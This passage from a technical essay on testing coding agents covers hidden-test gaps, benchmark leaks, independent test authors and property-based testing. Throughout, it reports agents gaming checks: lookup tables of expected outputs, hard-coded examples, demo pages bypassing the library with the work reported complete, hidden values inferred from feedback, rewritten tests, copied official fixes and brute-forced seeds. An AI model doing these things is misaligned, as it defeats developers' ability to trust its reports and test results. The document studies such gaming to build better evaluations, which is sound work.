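Zhao and colleagues applied the same split to coding agents. The 30 tasks in SpecBench range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine features, and the agent receives no results from them. In the task of building an SQL database, for example, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a hidden test may do all three in one query. For each finished program, the researchers calculated

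gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, so those scores hardly distinguished good programs from bad ones. The gap tended to grow with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, length predicts the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21).

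One of the largest gaps between visible and hidden test results came from a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a compiler already on the computer, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its own "compiler" looked up each input program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

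The agent had written a better program earlier in the same run, a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search program AIDE chose between the agent's versions by their visible scores, so it selected the lookup table.

### Whether every gap is reward hacking

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap", but they found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. A more common failure was "feature isolation", in which an agent writes each feature separately and the features do not work together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, partly because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a join. The researchers say this failure was not deliberate.

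Dijkstra's point about programs with many components also makes some gap likely, even if the agent has not gamed anything. If each feature works in 95 percent of its uses, independently of the others, tests of a single feature pass 95 percent of the time, while tests that combine five features pass 0.95^5, or 77 percent, of the time, a gap of 18 points.

The comparison between models also suggests that skill affects the SpecBench gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, whereas in ImpossibleBench the more capable models generally gamed more of the tasks. If the SpecBench gap mainly measured willingness to cheat, the stronger models would probably not have smaller gaps.

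A compiler from outside the experiment gives another reason for doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, and the compiler's developers tested it on a well-known suite of more than 900 C programs, but never on SpecBench. It passed 97.8 percent of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The compiler handled most valid programs correctly, but it also accepted invalid ones, such as a program that called a function with too many arguments. The suite used during development contained only valid programs. "Incomplete testing" describes this result better than "reward hacking," the label Zhao and colleagues apply to it.

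A developer needs tests that cannot be memorised if the agent builds a lookup table, but if it has overlooked how features interact, showing it a test of the interaction may be enough. When the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible suite, the gap on the SQL database fell from 35 to 9 points. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks, which suggests that the agents found those combinations hard to build even when they could test them.

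### A good score on two examples

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on building new agents for tasks such as translating scientific PDFs. In ten of the tasks, the coding agent starts with an empty folder, a written requirement and two example cases. It can submit its work repeatedly and receives scores and a summary of the problems on those two cases. The researchers then freeze the new agent and run it on six hidden cases, without returning the results to the coding agent. A language model grades each case against a rubric the researchers derived from the requirement.

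In 11 of the 50 runs, the final score on the examples was at least 90 out of 100, but the average score on the hidden cases in those runs was 9.9. In one of them, the agent had hard-coded its two examples. Most of the gap is probably because the hidden cases deliberately cover parts of the requirement that the examples leave out, and because many of the delivered programs did not work at all. Across all the runs, 58 percent of the hidden executions that the researchers traced failed outright, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time.

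Five further tasks give a fairer comparison because their examples and hidden cases come from the same pool, so the hidden cases should not be systematically harder. In each task, the coding agent improves an existing agent. On average, the improved agents gained 13.1 points on the examples and 1.8 on the hidden cases. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro prepared instructions for the kinds of task in the examples, then used keywords to match each task with those instructions. The score rose 59.4 points on the examples and fell 15.1 on the hidden cases. Luck also inflates the gains on the examples, because the benchmark keeps whichever version scored highest on them.

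Withholding all the examples would be worse. In a smaller experiment on PDF translation, all three agents given no examples scored 0 on the hidden cases. The average was 34.3 with two examples and 33.2 with four. Agents need some visible tests to find out whether their program runs and what its output should look like. The hidden tests must check only behaviour stated in the written requirement, since correct work will fail a test of unstated behaviour.

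### Passing hidden tests without the requested library

Hidden tests can also miss what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library, switching from React to Angular, another framework for web interfaces. The agents could run and read the original, so its behaviour served as the specification. The researchers had 222 tests of that behaviour. Testing the table in a browser requires a page that displays it, so the tests ran on a demo page that was meant to use the library.

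GitHub's Copilot agent did the work in 18 runs, half with Claude Opus 4.7 and half with GPT-5.5. In one of the three conditions, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other two, they could run the tests as often as they liked and see each test's name and result, but not its code. The instructions for one of these two conditions called the tests "a development aid, not … the goal", and the instructions for the other left out this warning and some other guidance.

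| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7: tests passed | GPT-5.5: tests passed | Runs that bypassed part of the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Results available, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 6 |
| Results available, looser instructions | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 | 5 of 6 |

In the run that scored 161, the agent had access to the tests but never ran them. The other 11 runs with access scored 221 or 222. In 7 of these, however, the demo page used its own code for selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns or keyboard navigation instead of using the library. Sometimes the library had an unused version of the same feature, and sometimes it had none. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent put everything into a single file of 1,758 lines, delivered no library, passed 221 tests and reported that the work was complete.

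Ma and colleagues first read the code to determine which parts of the library each demo page used. To confirm the result, they disabled a part of the library by replacing its code with code that does nothing, then reran the tests for that feature. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed after the library's resizing code was disabled, so the tests must have been exercising something else. The same change to a library that Claude had connected properly made 12 of the 29 tests fail. The researchers disabled all 12 unused parts they had found, and the test results did not change.

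A developer can do the same with `merge_intervals` in a room calendar that is supposed to use it, by temporarily replacing the function with this:

```python
def merge_intervals(intervals):
    return []
```

If the calendar's tests still pass, they are not testing `merge_intervals`, perhaps because the agent wrote a second copy of the merging code inside the calendar. If the tests fail, the calendar uses the function, but this doesn't show whether the original function was correct.

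Ma and colleagues do not call the bypassing reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and the agents could not read them. But those agents still passed without delivering the library that the specification required. They could do this because they controlled the page on which the tests ran. The runs without access to the tests produced no demo pages, so the researchers wrote a small page around each library. If developers always supply that page, an agent cannot pass by putting the features outside the library.

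Access to the test results also did some good. Agents without it built real libraries, but these lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours, while four of Claude's runs with access passed all 222 tests through a working library. The study covered only one task and two models, so it cannot show how common the bypassing is elsewhere.

### How feedback weakens hidden tests

A short calculation shows how much an agent's access to results can cost. Suppose a program is wrong on at least 1 percent of inputs, and the hidden suite consists of 300 inputs that the developer has drawn independently at random, with a reliable oracle for each. The program passes any one test with a probability of at most 0.99, so it passes all of them with a probability of at most

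0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

or about 5 percent. The 1 percent refers to inputs as the developer draws them. If each test contains two random intervals with four different endpoints, one is nested inside the other a third of the time. Just ten tests would then miss the fault in `merge_intervals` with a probability of only (2/3)^10, or 1.7 percent. Rarer faults are much harder to catch: a program that is wrong on 0.1 percent of inputs passes 300 tests 74 percent of the time. The calculation does not apply to tests that somebody chose by hand, because those are not a random sample.

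Now suppose the agent can submit up to *k* programs, learns only whether each one passed the whole suite, and stops at the first pass. Until then, the only answer it can receive is "fail". For any given set of random choices by the model, its first program, the program it would write after one failure, and so on are therefore settled regardless of which tests the developer has drawn. The probability that a program wrong on at least 1 percent of inputs gets through is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual programs. With *n* tests, this gives

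P(such a program passes) ≤ *k* × 0.99^*n*

With 20 tries and 300 tests, the bound is 98 percent, which guarantees almost nothing. Doubling the suite to 600 tests brings it back to 20 × 0.99^600, or about 5 percent. Keeping it there takes about 230 more tests for each tenfold increase in tries.

The argument depends on the agent learning only whether each try passed. If it also learns how many of the *n* tests failed, each failed try has *n* possible outcomes, and the agent can respond to each with a different program. By the 20th try there are *n*^19 possible histories, and so up to *n*^19 different programs. The bound adds up the probabilities for all of them, so the developer would need about 19,000 tests to keep it at 5 percent.

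If the agent learns the result of every test, adding tests no longer helps. A single failed try has 2^*n* − 1 possible outcomes, so the bound for the second program alone is about 2^*n* × 0.99^*n*, or 1.98^*n*, which grows with the number of tests. The calculation therefore no longer rules out a program that the agent has fitted to the suite, although a wrong program will not necessarily pass. The agent may well use the results to find and repair real faults, as the students and the Copilot agents presumably tried to do.

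The number of tries has to include every earlier submission whose result could have influenced the current program, including those by other agents or earlier versions of the model. Machine-learning researchers have the same problem when many people tune models against one held-out dataset. Dwork and colleagues (2015) proposed adding noise to the results reported from it so that researchers can safely reuse the dataset. Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a leaderboard that shows a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best.

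*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents exploited detailed feedback during the development of a benchmark of tasks that take many hours. In one task, agents had to predict the flow of a fluid behind a cylinder, and the grader returned the size of the error for each hidden case. An agent can work out a hidden value from such errors. If a guess of 0 is off by 4 and a guess of 10 is off by 6, the value must be 4. Over more than 400 submissions, one agent worked out the hidden values this way and put them in a lookup table, which scored a perfect 1.000. The best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165.

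In two other tasks, a high score could depend on chance. In one, an agent wrote a program to play the game NetHack. The agent removed the program's fixed random seed, the number that makes its random choices repeatable, because more variable results gave it a better chance of a lucky high score. Its best score in 311 submissions was 1,501, but its average was 484. The other task, controlling a simulated walking robot, always used the same seed for grading. One program scored 301.5 with that seed but averaged about 12 over 100 other trials.

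Zhu and colleagues revised or removed the affected tasks. They reduced or combined the feedback that could reveal answers, limited the number of submissions, required a wait between submissions, and graded programs with random behaviour on several hidden seeds.

An ordinary team can combine these ideas by using three test suites. The agent runs the visible suite as often as it likes. It can also submit its code to a hidden suite a limited number of times, and learns only whether it passed. At the end, the developer runs a third suite that has never returned any results. If the agent needs to see a hidden test to repair a fault, the developer can move that test to the visible suite and write a new hidden one.

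### StrongDM's scenarios

StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to computer systems, has tried to replace code review with hidden tests. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team there whose rules forbid people to write or review code. The team's agents soon found that they could pass a narrow test with a function containing only `return true`, or rewrite tests stored with the code.

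The team therefore writes "scenarios", which describe from start to finish how somebody would use the product, and often stores them outside the codebase. A scenario for a room calendar might have one user book a room from 1 to 10, a second user add a booking from 2 to 3, and a third check whether the room is free at 5. The agents run thousands of scenarios per hour against imitations of services such as Slack, Jira and Google Docs. A language model judges the results. The team's "satisfaction" score is the share of observed runs that would probably satisfy the user.

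The programmer Simon Willison visited the team in October 2025. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026), he compares the scenarios to the work of an outside quality-assurance team, which is expensive but very effective. The score also suits products that contain a language model, because they may respond differently each time and a single pass or failure is weak evidence of how well they work.

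A satisfaction score depends on how accurate its judge is. If the software satisfies users in 80 percent of runs, and the judge accepts all of those along with half of the failures, the score will be 90 percent. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* warns that a model judging another model's code may share its blind spots, and notes that there is no industry standard for what score is high enough. The imitation services raise a similar concern, because coding agents built them from public documentation. Their creator did give the agents an outside check by having them make the imitations work with the services' widely used client libraries.

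McCarthy's account shows that a small team can work this way, but it gives no figures for defects in the finished software, for how often the judge agrees with real users, or for how the method compares with ordinary tests. McCarthy also writes that the specifications and scenarios "drive" the agents until their work converges, which suggests that the agents receive some kind of result from the scenarios. If so, the scenarios lose some of their value as hidden tests, however well the team protects the files.

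### How hidden tests and answers leak

When a benchmark uses real bugs that have already been fixed, the fix is often public, and the tests may be too. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain used an AI auditor to examine 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The agent found the official fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word in 57 percent of the runs, and extracted it from the project's version history in 9 percent. In 63 percent of the runs that solved their task, the agent had retrieved the fix.

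A few agents obtained the hidden tests. One found a copy of the benchmark on a web page that showed both the tests and the official fix. Another obtained the test files and hard-coded the error message they checked for.

The agent can also learn from its environment that an answer exists. One task concerned a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. The agent could not reproduce the bug with the machine's copy of jq because that copy was newer than the fix. It concluded that somebody had already fixed the bug and was then more inclined to look for the existing fix than to work one out itself.

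Jain then replaced each project's history with a single starting version and blocked all network access except to approved sources of software packages, a slightly looser rule than SWE-Bench Pro V2's network lock. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Opus 4.8 had retrieved the answer on more than half of all the tasks but lost only 14 points without access, so it could evidently solve many of them by itself, though the original scores could not show which ones. Jain also saw more retrieval when the prompt told the agent to keep working without stopping.

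*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a score as misleading only if the benchmark exposed something that could raise the score, the run shows how this affected the result, and the grader gave credit for it. A score is therefore not counted as misleading if the agent read a hidden file but made no use of it. The definition does include cases where the agent did nothing to exploit a flaw, such as when a benchmark gives full marks to an empty submission.

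The researchers had a language model apply this rule to 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. It found misleading scores in 67 percent of 494 successful runs on Frontier Science, a set of research questions, mostly because agents had copied from the papers behind the questions. In one software task from SWE-bench Pro, the agent could read the repaired code and the hidden tests. Several other benchmarks had no misleading scores. For five of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, the researchers had selected runs that already looked suspicious, so the rates there do not show how common the problem is. On 53 runs that people had also labelled, the model found 29 of 38 cases of copying and raised two false alarms.

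Shao and colleagues also compared scores with and without the shortcut to measure how much a leak can raise them. In five cases, the shortcut raised the score by between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only cases that allowed a fair comparison were included, so the results are weak evidence of the average effect.

An agent may be able to reproduce randomly generated tests if it can run the generator and work out the seed. In an experiment by Shao and colleagues, an agent had to choose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards, and a visible setting determined the random seed. The agent tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the first situation it had faced, and then it knew the best option in every round. A developer who tests `merge_intervals` on random lists could make the same mistake by using the seed 0 and leaving the generator in the project, because the agent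 could then produce every hidden test itself. The test server should choose a new random seed after the agent has submitted its code.

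## Tests written by someone other than the coding agent

A well-hidden test can still accept wrong code if its author misreads the specification the same way the coding agent does. A separate author makes this less likely, but how much less depends on who the author is.

### Five possible authors

| Author | What the author sees | Reward | Mistakes still shared with the coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who wants the software | Their own intentions, past problems and the specification | Software that works for them | Cases they left out of the specification and forget again when writing tests |
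| A separate tester | Only the specification | Usually just completing the job | Misreadings that the wording invites, and anything the specification omits |
| A fresh session of the same model | Whatever the developer passes on | Finishing the tests | The model's habitual misreadings and favourite examples |
| A different model | Whatever the developer passes on | Finishing the tests | Mistakes that many models make |
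| A tester rewarded for breaking the code | The specification, and often the code | Tests that the code fails | Those of whichever person or model does the testing |

The person who wants the software is the only test author who knows what the specification leaves out. Someone who has seen a booked room appear free will think to test what happens when one time slot falls inside another, even without reading any code. StrongDM tries to capture this knowledge in its scenarios.

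A separate tester who has not seen the code cannot copy its output into the tests as the expected answers. In programming contests, for example, the people who set the problems write the tests without seeing any entries. This protection disappears if the specification was derived from the code.

A fresh session of the same model has not seen the coder's earlier decisions, so they can't influence the tests it writes. It will usually catch a mistake the model makes in one session out of five, such as misreading "half-open", but it will hardly help with a clause the model misreads nearly every time. Giving the session different information may help more. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a checker with an independent source adds different evidence even when it runs on the same model. For `merge_intervals`, that source could be a list of complaints from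 the calendar's users.

### Why simple rewards fail

Rewarding a tester for results seems an obvious way to get better tests. But a tester that earns a reward whenever the code fails can write a test that no program passes, and one that earns a reward whenever the code passes can write a test that every program passes:

```python
def test_impossible():
    assert False

def test_empty():
    pass
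```

Banning these two forms would not help much, because the tester could still wrongly expect [1,7) for the inputs [1,3) and [2,6), or check only that an empty list stays empty.

A better reward has to take into account which programs are correct. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, built such a reward into a training method called CURE. For each problem, one model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the system runs every program on every test. It also has trusted tests for the problem, and it treats a program as correct if it passes all of those. The reward for a generated test is then:

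- the number of wrong programs that fail it, if every correct program passes it;
- minus the number of wrong programs that pass it, if any correct program fails it.

Suppose ten of the 16 versions of `merge_intervals` are correct and six have the fault with nested intervals:

| Generated test | Programs that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| `test_empty` | All 16 | 0 |
| `test_impossible` | None | 0 |
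| Expects [1,10) for [1,10) and [2,3) | The 10 correct ones | +6 |
| Expects [1,3) for [1,10) and [2,3) | The 6 faulty ones | −6 |

The reward comes from a calculation of when generated tests can pick out the right program. Let *u* be the probability that a generated test is right, *a* the probability that a wrong program passes a right test, and *b* the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test. If correct programs pass all right tests and fail all wrong ones, a correct program's average lead over a wrong one, per test, is

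μ = *u*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *u*)*b*

If μ is positive and the tests are independent, adding tests makes it almost certain that the correct program passes more of them than the wrong one, but if μ is negative, adding tests favours the wrong program. With *u* = 0.3, *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.1, μ is 0.11, so the tests are useful even though most of them are wrong. But if the tests often share the programs' misreadings, *b* might rise to 0.4, which would lower μ to −0.10.

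CURE raised the share of correct tests by an average of 37.8 percentage points in two Qwen2.5 models, and the share of correct programs by 5.3 points. In a comparison run, the researchers rewarded a test only for being passed by all the correct programs, which encourages trivial tests. Wrong programs then passed 42.2 percent of the correct tests, compared with 36.5 percent under the full reward. A tester trained with CURE could also supply the rewards for training another model, and that model improved about as much as it did with trusted tests.

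Later methods mostly keep some trusted source, such as a reference solution. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) train the coder and the tester as separate models with opposing rewards. They argue that a single model that sees its own code can write easy tests, because what it gains as a coder makes up for what it loses as a tester. A separate tester can safely read the code and target its weak points. Half of the tester's reward is for valid tests and half for tests that the code fails. They use a reference solution to determine which tests are valid and to correct wrong expected values. The resulting coders matched or outperformed coders trained on human-written tests.

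Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, call the drift towards trivial tests "permissiveness collapse". They reward a test according to how much its result reveals about a program's correctness, and only if correct programs are more likely to pass it than incorrect ones. They measure correctness using trusted data. *ZeroCoder* (2026) uses no trusted data and trains a model only on the interactions between the model's own programs and tests, so the method has to infer from these which programs are correct.

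### The Dixit rule

In the party game Dixit, a player gives a clue to a picture and scores only if some of the other players, but not all, identify it. A proposal from March 2026 applies a similar rule to tests, without a reference solution:

1. Several coders, each in its own container, receive the specification and write a program. None of them knows that the others exist.
2. Several testers, also isolated, receive only the specification. Each proposes a test.
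3. An ordinary script, with no language model in it, runs the test 20 times on every program. A single failure in the 20 runs counts as a fail.
4. If every program passes, the test is too easy. If more than 40 percent of the programs fail, it is too hard. Otherwise the script adds it to the suite. With five coders, this means that three or four must pass.
5. The script tells the tester only that its test was too easy or too hard, and asks for another. After two tests in a row that are too hard, it suspends the tester and tries those tests again in later rounds, when the coders may have improved.
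6. Every coder must pass the whole suite before the next round. The coders learn which numbered tests they failed, but never see the tests.

The script calls in a person if a coder cannot pass the suite, if the script has suspended all the testers, or if no tester can find another useful test.

The rule rejects `test_impossible` as too hard and `test_empty` as too easy. The agents share only the specification and cannot communicate, so the designer hopes that most of them will settle on the specification's natural meaning. They also do not know the rule, so they have no score to game. No model decides whether the work has succeeded, so persuasive comments in the code have no effect. The developer ends up with several complete programs and can compare their outputs on random inputs.

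The designer hopes for these properties but offers no experiments to support them, and describes the 20 runs and the 40 percent limit as guesses. The designer also warns that coders may agree because they share training data, and that the specification may not express what people want.

The rule has other weaknesses. The 20 runs remove tests that often fail at random, but not those that rarely do. With five correct programs, the script would keep a test that fails by accident in one run out of 40 about 60 percent of the time, because that is its chance of passing 20 times in a row. The coders also learn the result of every test, which is the kind of feedback that most weakens hidden tests. The rule rejects any test that all the programs fail, even if the test is right and has exposed a mistake they all share.

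*CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a related method in which one model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for a programming problem, with no trusted tests or reference solution. Among the tests that at least one program fails, the system finds the one that the most programs pass and asks the model to repair the programs that fail it. It then replaces tests that all or none of the programs pass. After up to five rounds, it chooses the program that passes the most tests and breaks ties by comparing the programs' outputs on random inputs.

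With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the share of correct tests rose from 14.6 to 78.3 percent, and the share of problems for which the system chose a correct program rose from 22.1 to 33.2 percent. The larger DeepSeek-V3.2 improved less, from 65.7 to 68.2 percent. Hu and colleagues explain that a strong model leaves little to repair, while a very weak one writes so many wrong tests that passing them no longer indicates correct code. These results support preferring tests that most but not all programs pass. CoSPlay shows the model the failing test and its own program's output, so the results are not evidence for the isolation in the Dixit proposal.

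### When the majority is wrong

The Dixit rule depends on the majority being right. Suppose five coders each misread a clause with probability 0.2. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least three misread it is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

or about 5.8 percent. If the coders always make the same mistake together, it is 20 percent. Adding coders helps only in the independent case: with 15, the probability of a wrong majority falls to 0.4 percent if their mistakes are independent and stays at 20 percent if they are identical.

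Coders who never communicate can still make the same mistake, because some clauses are harder than others. Suppose every coder reads three out of four clauses correctly but misreads the fourth with probability 0.8. Each coder's average error rate is still 20 percent. But a majority now misreads the hard clause 94 percent of the time, so a vote gets 23.6 percent of all clauses wrong on average, slightly more than a single coder does.

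The Dixit rule does harm when three of the five coders misread the task in the same way. A test that expects the wrong answer then passes on three programs, so the script keeps it, and the two coders who were right must change their code.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Engineers had proposed running several versions of critical software and taking a majority vote. In the study, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification, which had been cleared of ambiguities through earlier use, and were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests.

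Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

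Many of the shared faults were mistakes in mathematics. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Some faults appeared in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting might still be useful, but that calculations that assumed the programs failed independently would overstate its reliability.

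Coding agents also make shared mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 initial tests. When these programs were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs contained the same error, across all three languages and several companies' agents. The programs were supposed to find the smallest circle around three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

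Voting still helped on average. Ron and colleagues formed every possible team of three programs, and the mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a team. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst team 419 times. A vote overrides a fault that only one program has, but two programs with the same fault outvote the third.

A test misses a mistake when the tester and the coder arrive at the same wrong answer. If their answers differ, the test fails and somebody can investigate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, they chose the same one 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if models picked wrong answers at random. On 12,032 questions answered by 349 models, the figures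 were 42 and 13 percent.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, so a tester from another company is a sensible choice. But accurate models also agreed more with one another, whichever company made them. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, models less accurate than the grader scored too high, because mistakes they shared with it were marked correct. The study did not involve programming, so a developer can't use the 60 percent as an estimate for code. Models could also agree on more than a third of their errors without having learned the same habits, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Even so, a developer should not assume that two models' errors are independent.

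### Agents as auditors of human tests

Agents can find faults that careful human testers miss, provided the correct answers come from another source. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined 106 problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site with expert-written hidden tests. The researchers gave five agents each problem's statement and one correct solution, but not the official tests or the submissions to be checked. Each agent wrote a test suite, and the researchers ran up to 50 of its inputs per problem on 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted.

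A failure counted only if it passed several checks. Eight accepted solutions by other people determined the expected output, and simple programs that try every possibility were used to settle disputes. A separate program, written from the problem statement alone, confirmed that the input was allowed. Codex, running GPT-5.4, exposed 589 accepted programs that were wrong, and the five agents together exposed 906, or 4.4 percent of the sample. The official tests had missed these faults, even though independent human authors had written the tests without seeing the programs.

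The checks were necessary. The researchers dropped 1,094 programs flagged as incorrect that had failed only on inputs the problem did not allow. They withdrew another 125 flags in Codex's results after a vote among 80 accepted submissions went against the eight reference solutions. All but two of those 125 came from a single problem.

The agents' tests caught between 91.9 and 93.2 percent of the programs that AtCoder had rejected for logic errors, slightly fewer than the 93.6 percent that the official tests caught. Random inputs caught about 11 percentage points fewer than the official tests. In one comparison on newer problems from Codeforces, another contest site, an agent that could run and revise its work caught 90 percent of the faulty programs, while the same model caught 67 percent when it had to write the tests in a single reply.

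For the Codeforces problems, Xie and colleagues had programs written by language models vote on the expected outputs for 1,795 test inputs. In 15 cases, a shared wrong answer received more votes than the correct one, which came from solutions by people. That is less than 1 percent, but contest problems have unusually exact statements, and the voting programs had already passed the public examples. Most software projects have neither an exact statement nor a collection of accepted solutions, so someone has to provide the right answers another way.

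### What a person still has to decide

The intervals [1,2) and [2,3) touch but do not overlap, so the specification allows `merge_intervals` to return either [1,3) or the original pair. The faulty function shown earlier joins them because it compares endpoints with `<=` rather than `<`.

If five coders and several testers worked on this under the Dixit rule, the outcome would depend on how many coders happened to join the intervals:

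| Coders who join them | Test that expects [1,3) | Test that expects [1,2) and [2,3) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Too easy | Too hard |
| 3 or 4 | Kept | Too hard |
| 1 or 2 | Too hard | Kept |
| 0 | Too hard | Too easy |

When the coders disagree, the majority's choice becomes a requirement, and the others must change programs that already meet the specification. When they all agree, the suite contains neither test, and nothing alerts the developer to the choice. A different model or a tester rewarded for finding failures might raise the question but could not settle it, because the answer depends on what the calendar is for. If it only shows when a room is busy, [1,3) is simpler. If a cleaner comes between bookings, the calendar must keep the boundary at 2. If either result will do, the tests must accept both.

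Agents can make this decision easier for a person. Liang and colleagues describe TiCoder, a system that asks users for feedback on generated tests to find out what they want the code to do. A developer could also have several agents write the function, look for inputs on which their programs disagree, and show the user those inputs with the competing answers. This will not reveal a choice that all the agents made alike, so the user should also check a few examples on which they agree, especially where intervals touch, are empty or repeat. The developer should add the user's answers to the specification before anyone writes the final tests, so that the coder and the tester both work from them.

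## Checks built from properties and reference programs

Even after the user has decided how to handle touching intervals, a test such as `test_overlap` compares the code's output for one input with one stored answer. An agent that learns the stored answers can write code that returns them without solving the problem. A developer can instead write a rule that every correct answer must follow and have a program choose new inputs after the agent has submitted its code, so there are no stored answers to memorise.

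### A rule for `merge_intervals`

Property-based testing, which the Haskell library QuickCheck made popular from 2000, works this way. A property is a condition that every correct output must meet. The test consists of a generator, which draws inputs at random, and an oracle, which checks the property on each input and its output. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the claim under test as

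for every *x*: *pre*(*x*) ⇒ *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

where *f* is the program, *pre* picks out the valid inputs and *P* is the property. The test samples values of *x* because there are usually too many to try them all.

With Hypothesis, the usual Python library for this, a test of `merge_intervals` could look like this:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

def covered(intervals, x):
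    return any(start <= x < end for start, end in intervals)

def valid(intervals, result):
    ends = [p for pair in result for p in pair]
    points = ends + [p for pair in intervals for p in pair]
    return ends == sorted(ends) and all(
        covered(intervals, x) == covered(result, x) for x in points)

number = st.integers(0, 99)
interval = st.tuples(number, number).filter(lambda p: p[0] < p[1])

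@given(st.lists(interval))
def test_merge(intervals):
    assert valid(intervals, merge_intervals(list(intervals)))
```

The function `valid` contains the whole specification. Its first condition checks that the result's endpoints never decrease from left to right, as they must if the intervals are sorted and do not overlap. The second checks that the input and the result cover the same points. Coverage can only change at an endpoint, so if the two agree at every endpoint of both, they agree everywhere. For the input [1,10) and [2,3), this condition rejects the faulty answer [1,3) because the input covers 3 and the answer does not.

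The test gives the function a copy of the list, `list(intervals)`. Without the copy, a function could empty the original list and return an empty list, and `valid` would accept the answer because two empty lists cover the same points. The function should also run in a separate process that returns its answer as plain numbers, because GPT-5 has been known to return objects that compare as equal to anything.

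When a test fails, Hypothesis looks for a simpler input that still fails. This is called shrinking. The first failing input might be a list of eight intervals with endpoints up to 97. Hypothesis removes intervals and lowers numbers for as long as the test keeps failing. For the faulty function, the simplest failing list is [0,3) and [1,2), which shows the problem much more clearly.

A random search finds this fault quickly if the generator often produces nested intervals, even if the developer never thought of that case. Two intervals with four different random endpoints are nested a third of the time, because the smallest endpoint is equally likely to be paired with any of the other three, and the intervals are nested only if it is paired with the largest. The probability that twenty independent trials all miss the fault is therefore (2/3)^20, or about 0.03 percent.

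### New inputs for every submission

Fresh inputs also solve much of the feedback problem that hidden tests have. When a developer reuses the same hidden tests, an agent that sees each result can fit its next program to them, and adding tests does not help. If the developer instead draws *n* new inputs after each submission, a program that is wrong on at least 1 percent of inputs passes with a probability of at most 0.99^*n*, whatever the agent has learned from earlier inputs, because the new draw is independent of them. Over *k* submissions, the chance that any such program passes is therefore at most *k* × 0.99^*n*. This is the same bound as before, but for reused hidden tests it held only if the agent learned nothing except pass or fail. With fresh inputs, it holds even if the developer shows the agent every failing input, so the agent can use the shrunk counterexample to repair the code.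 The developer can also keep old failing inputs as regression tests, but they do not count towards *n*.

### Comparing two runs of the same program

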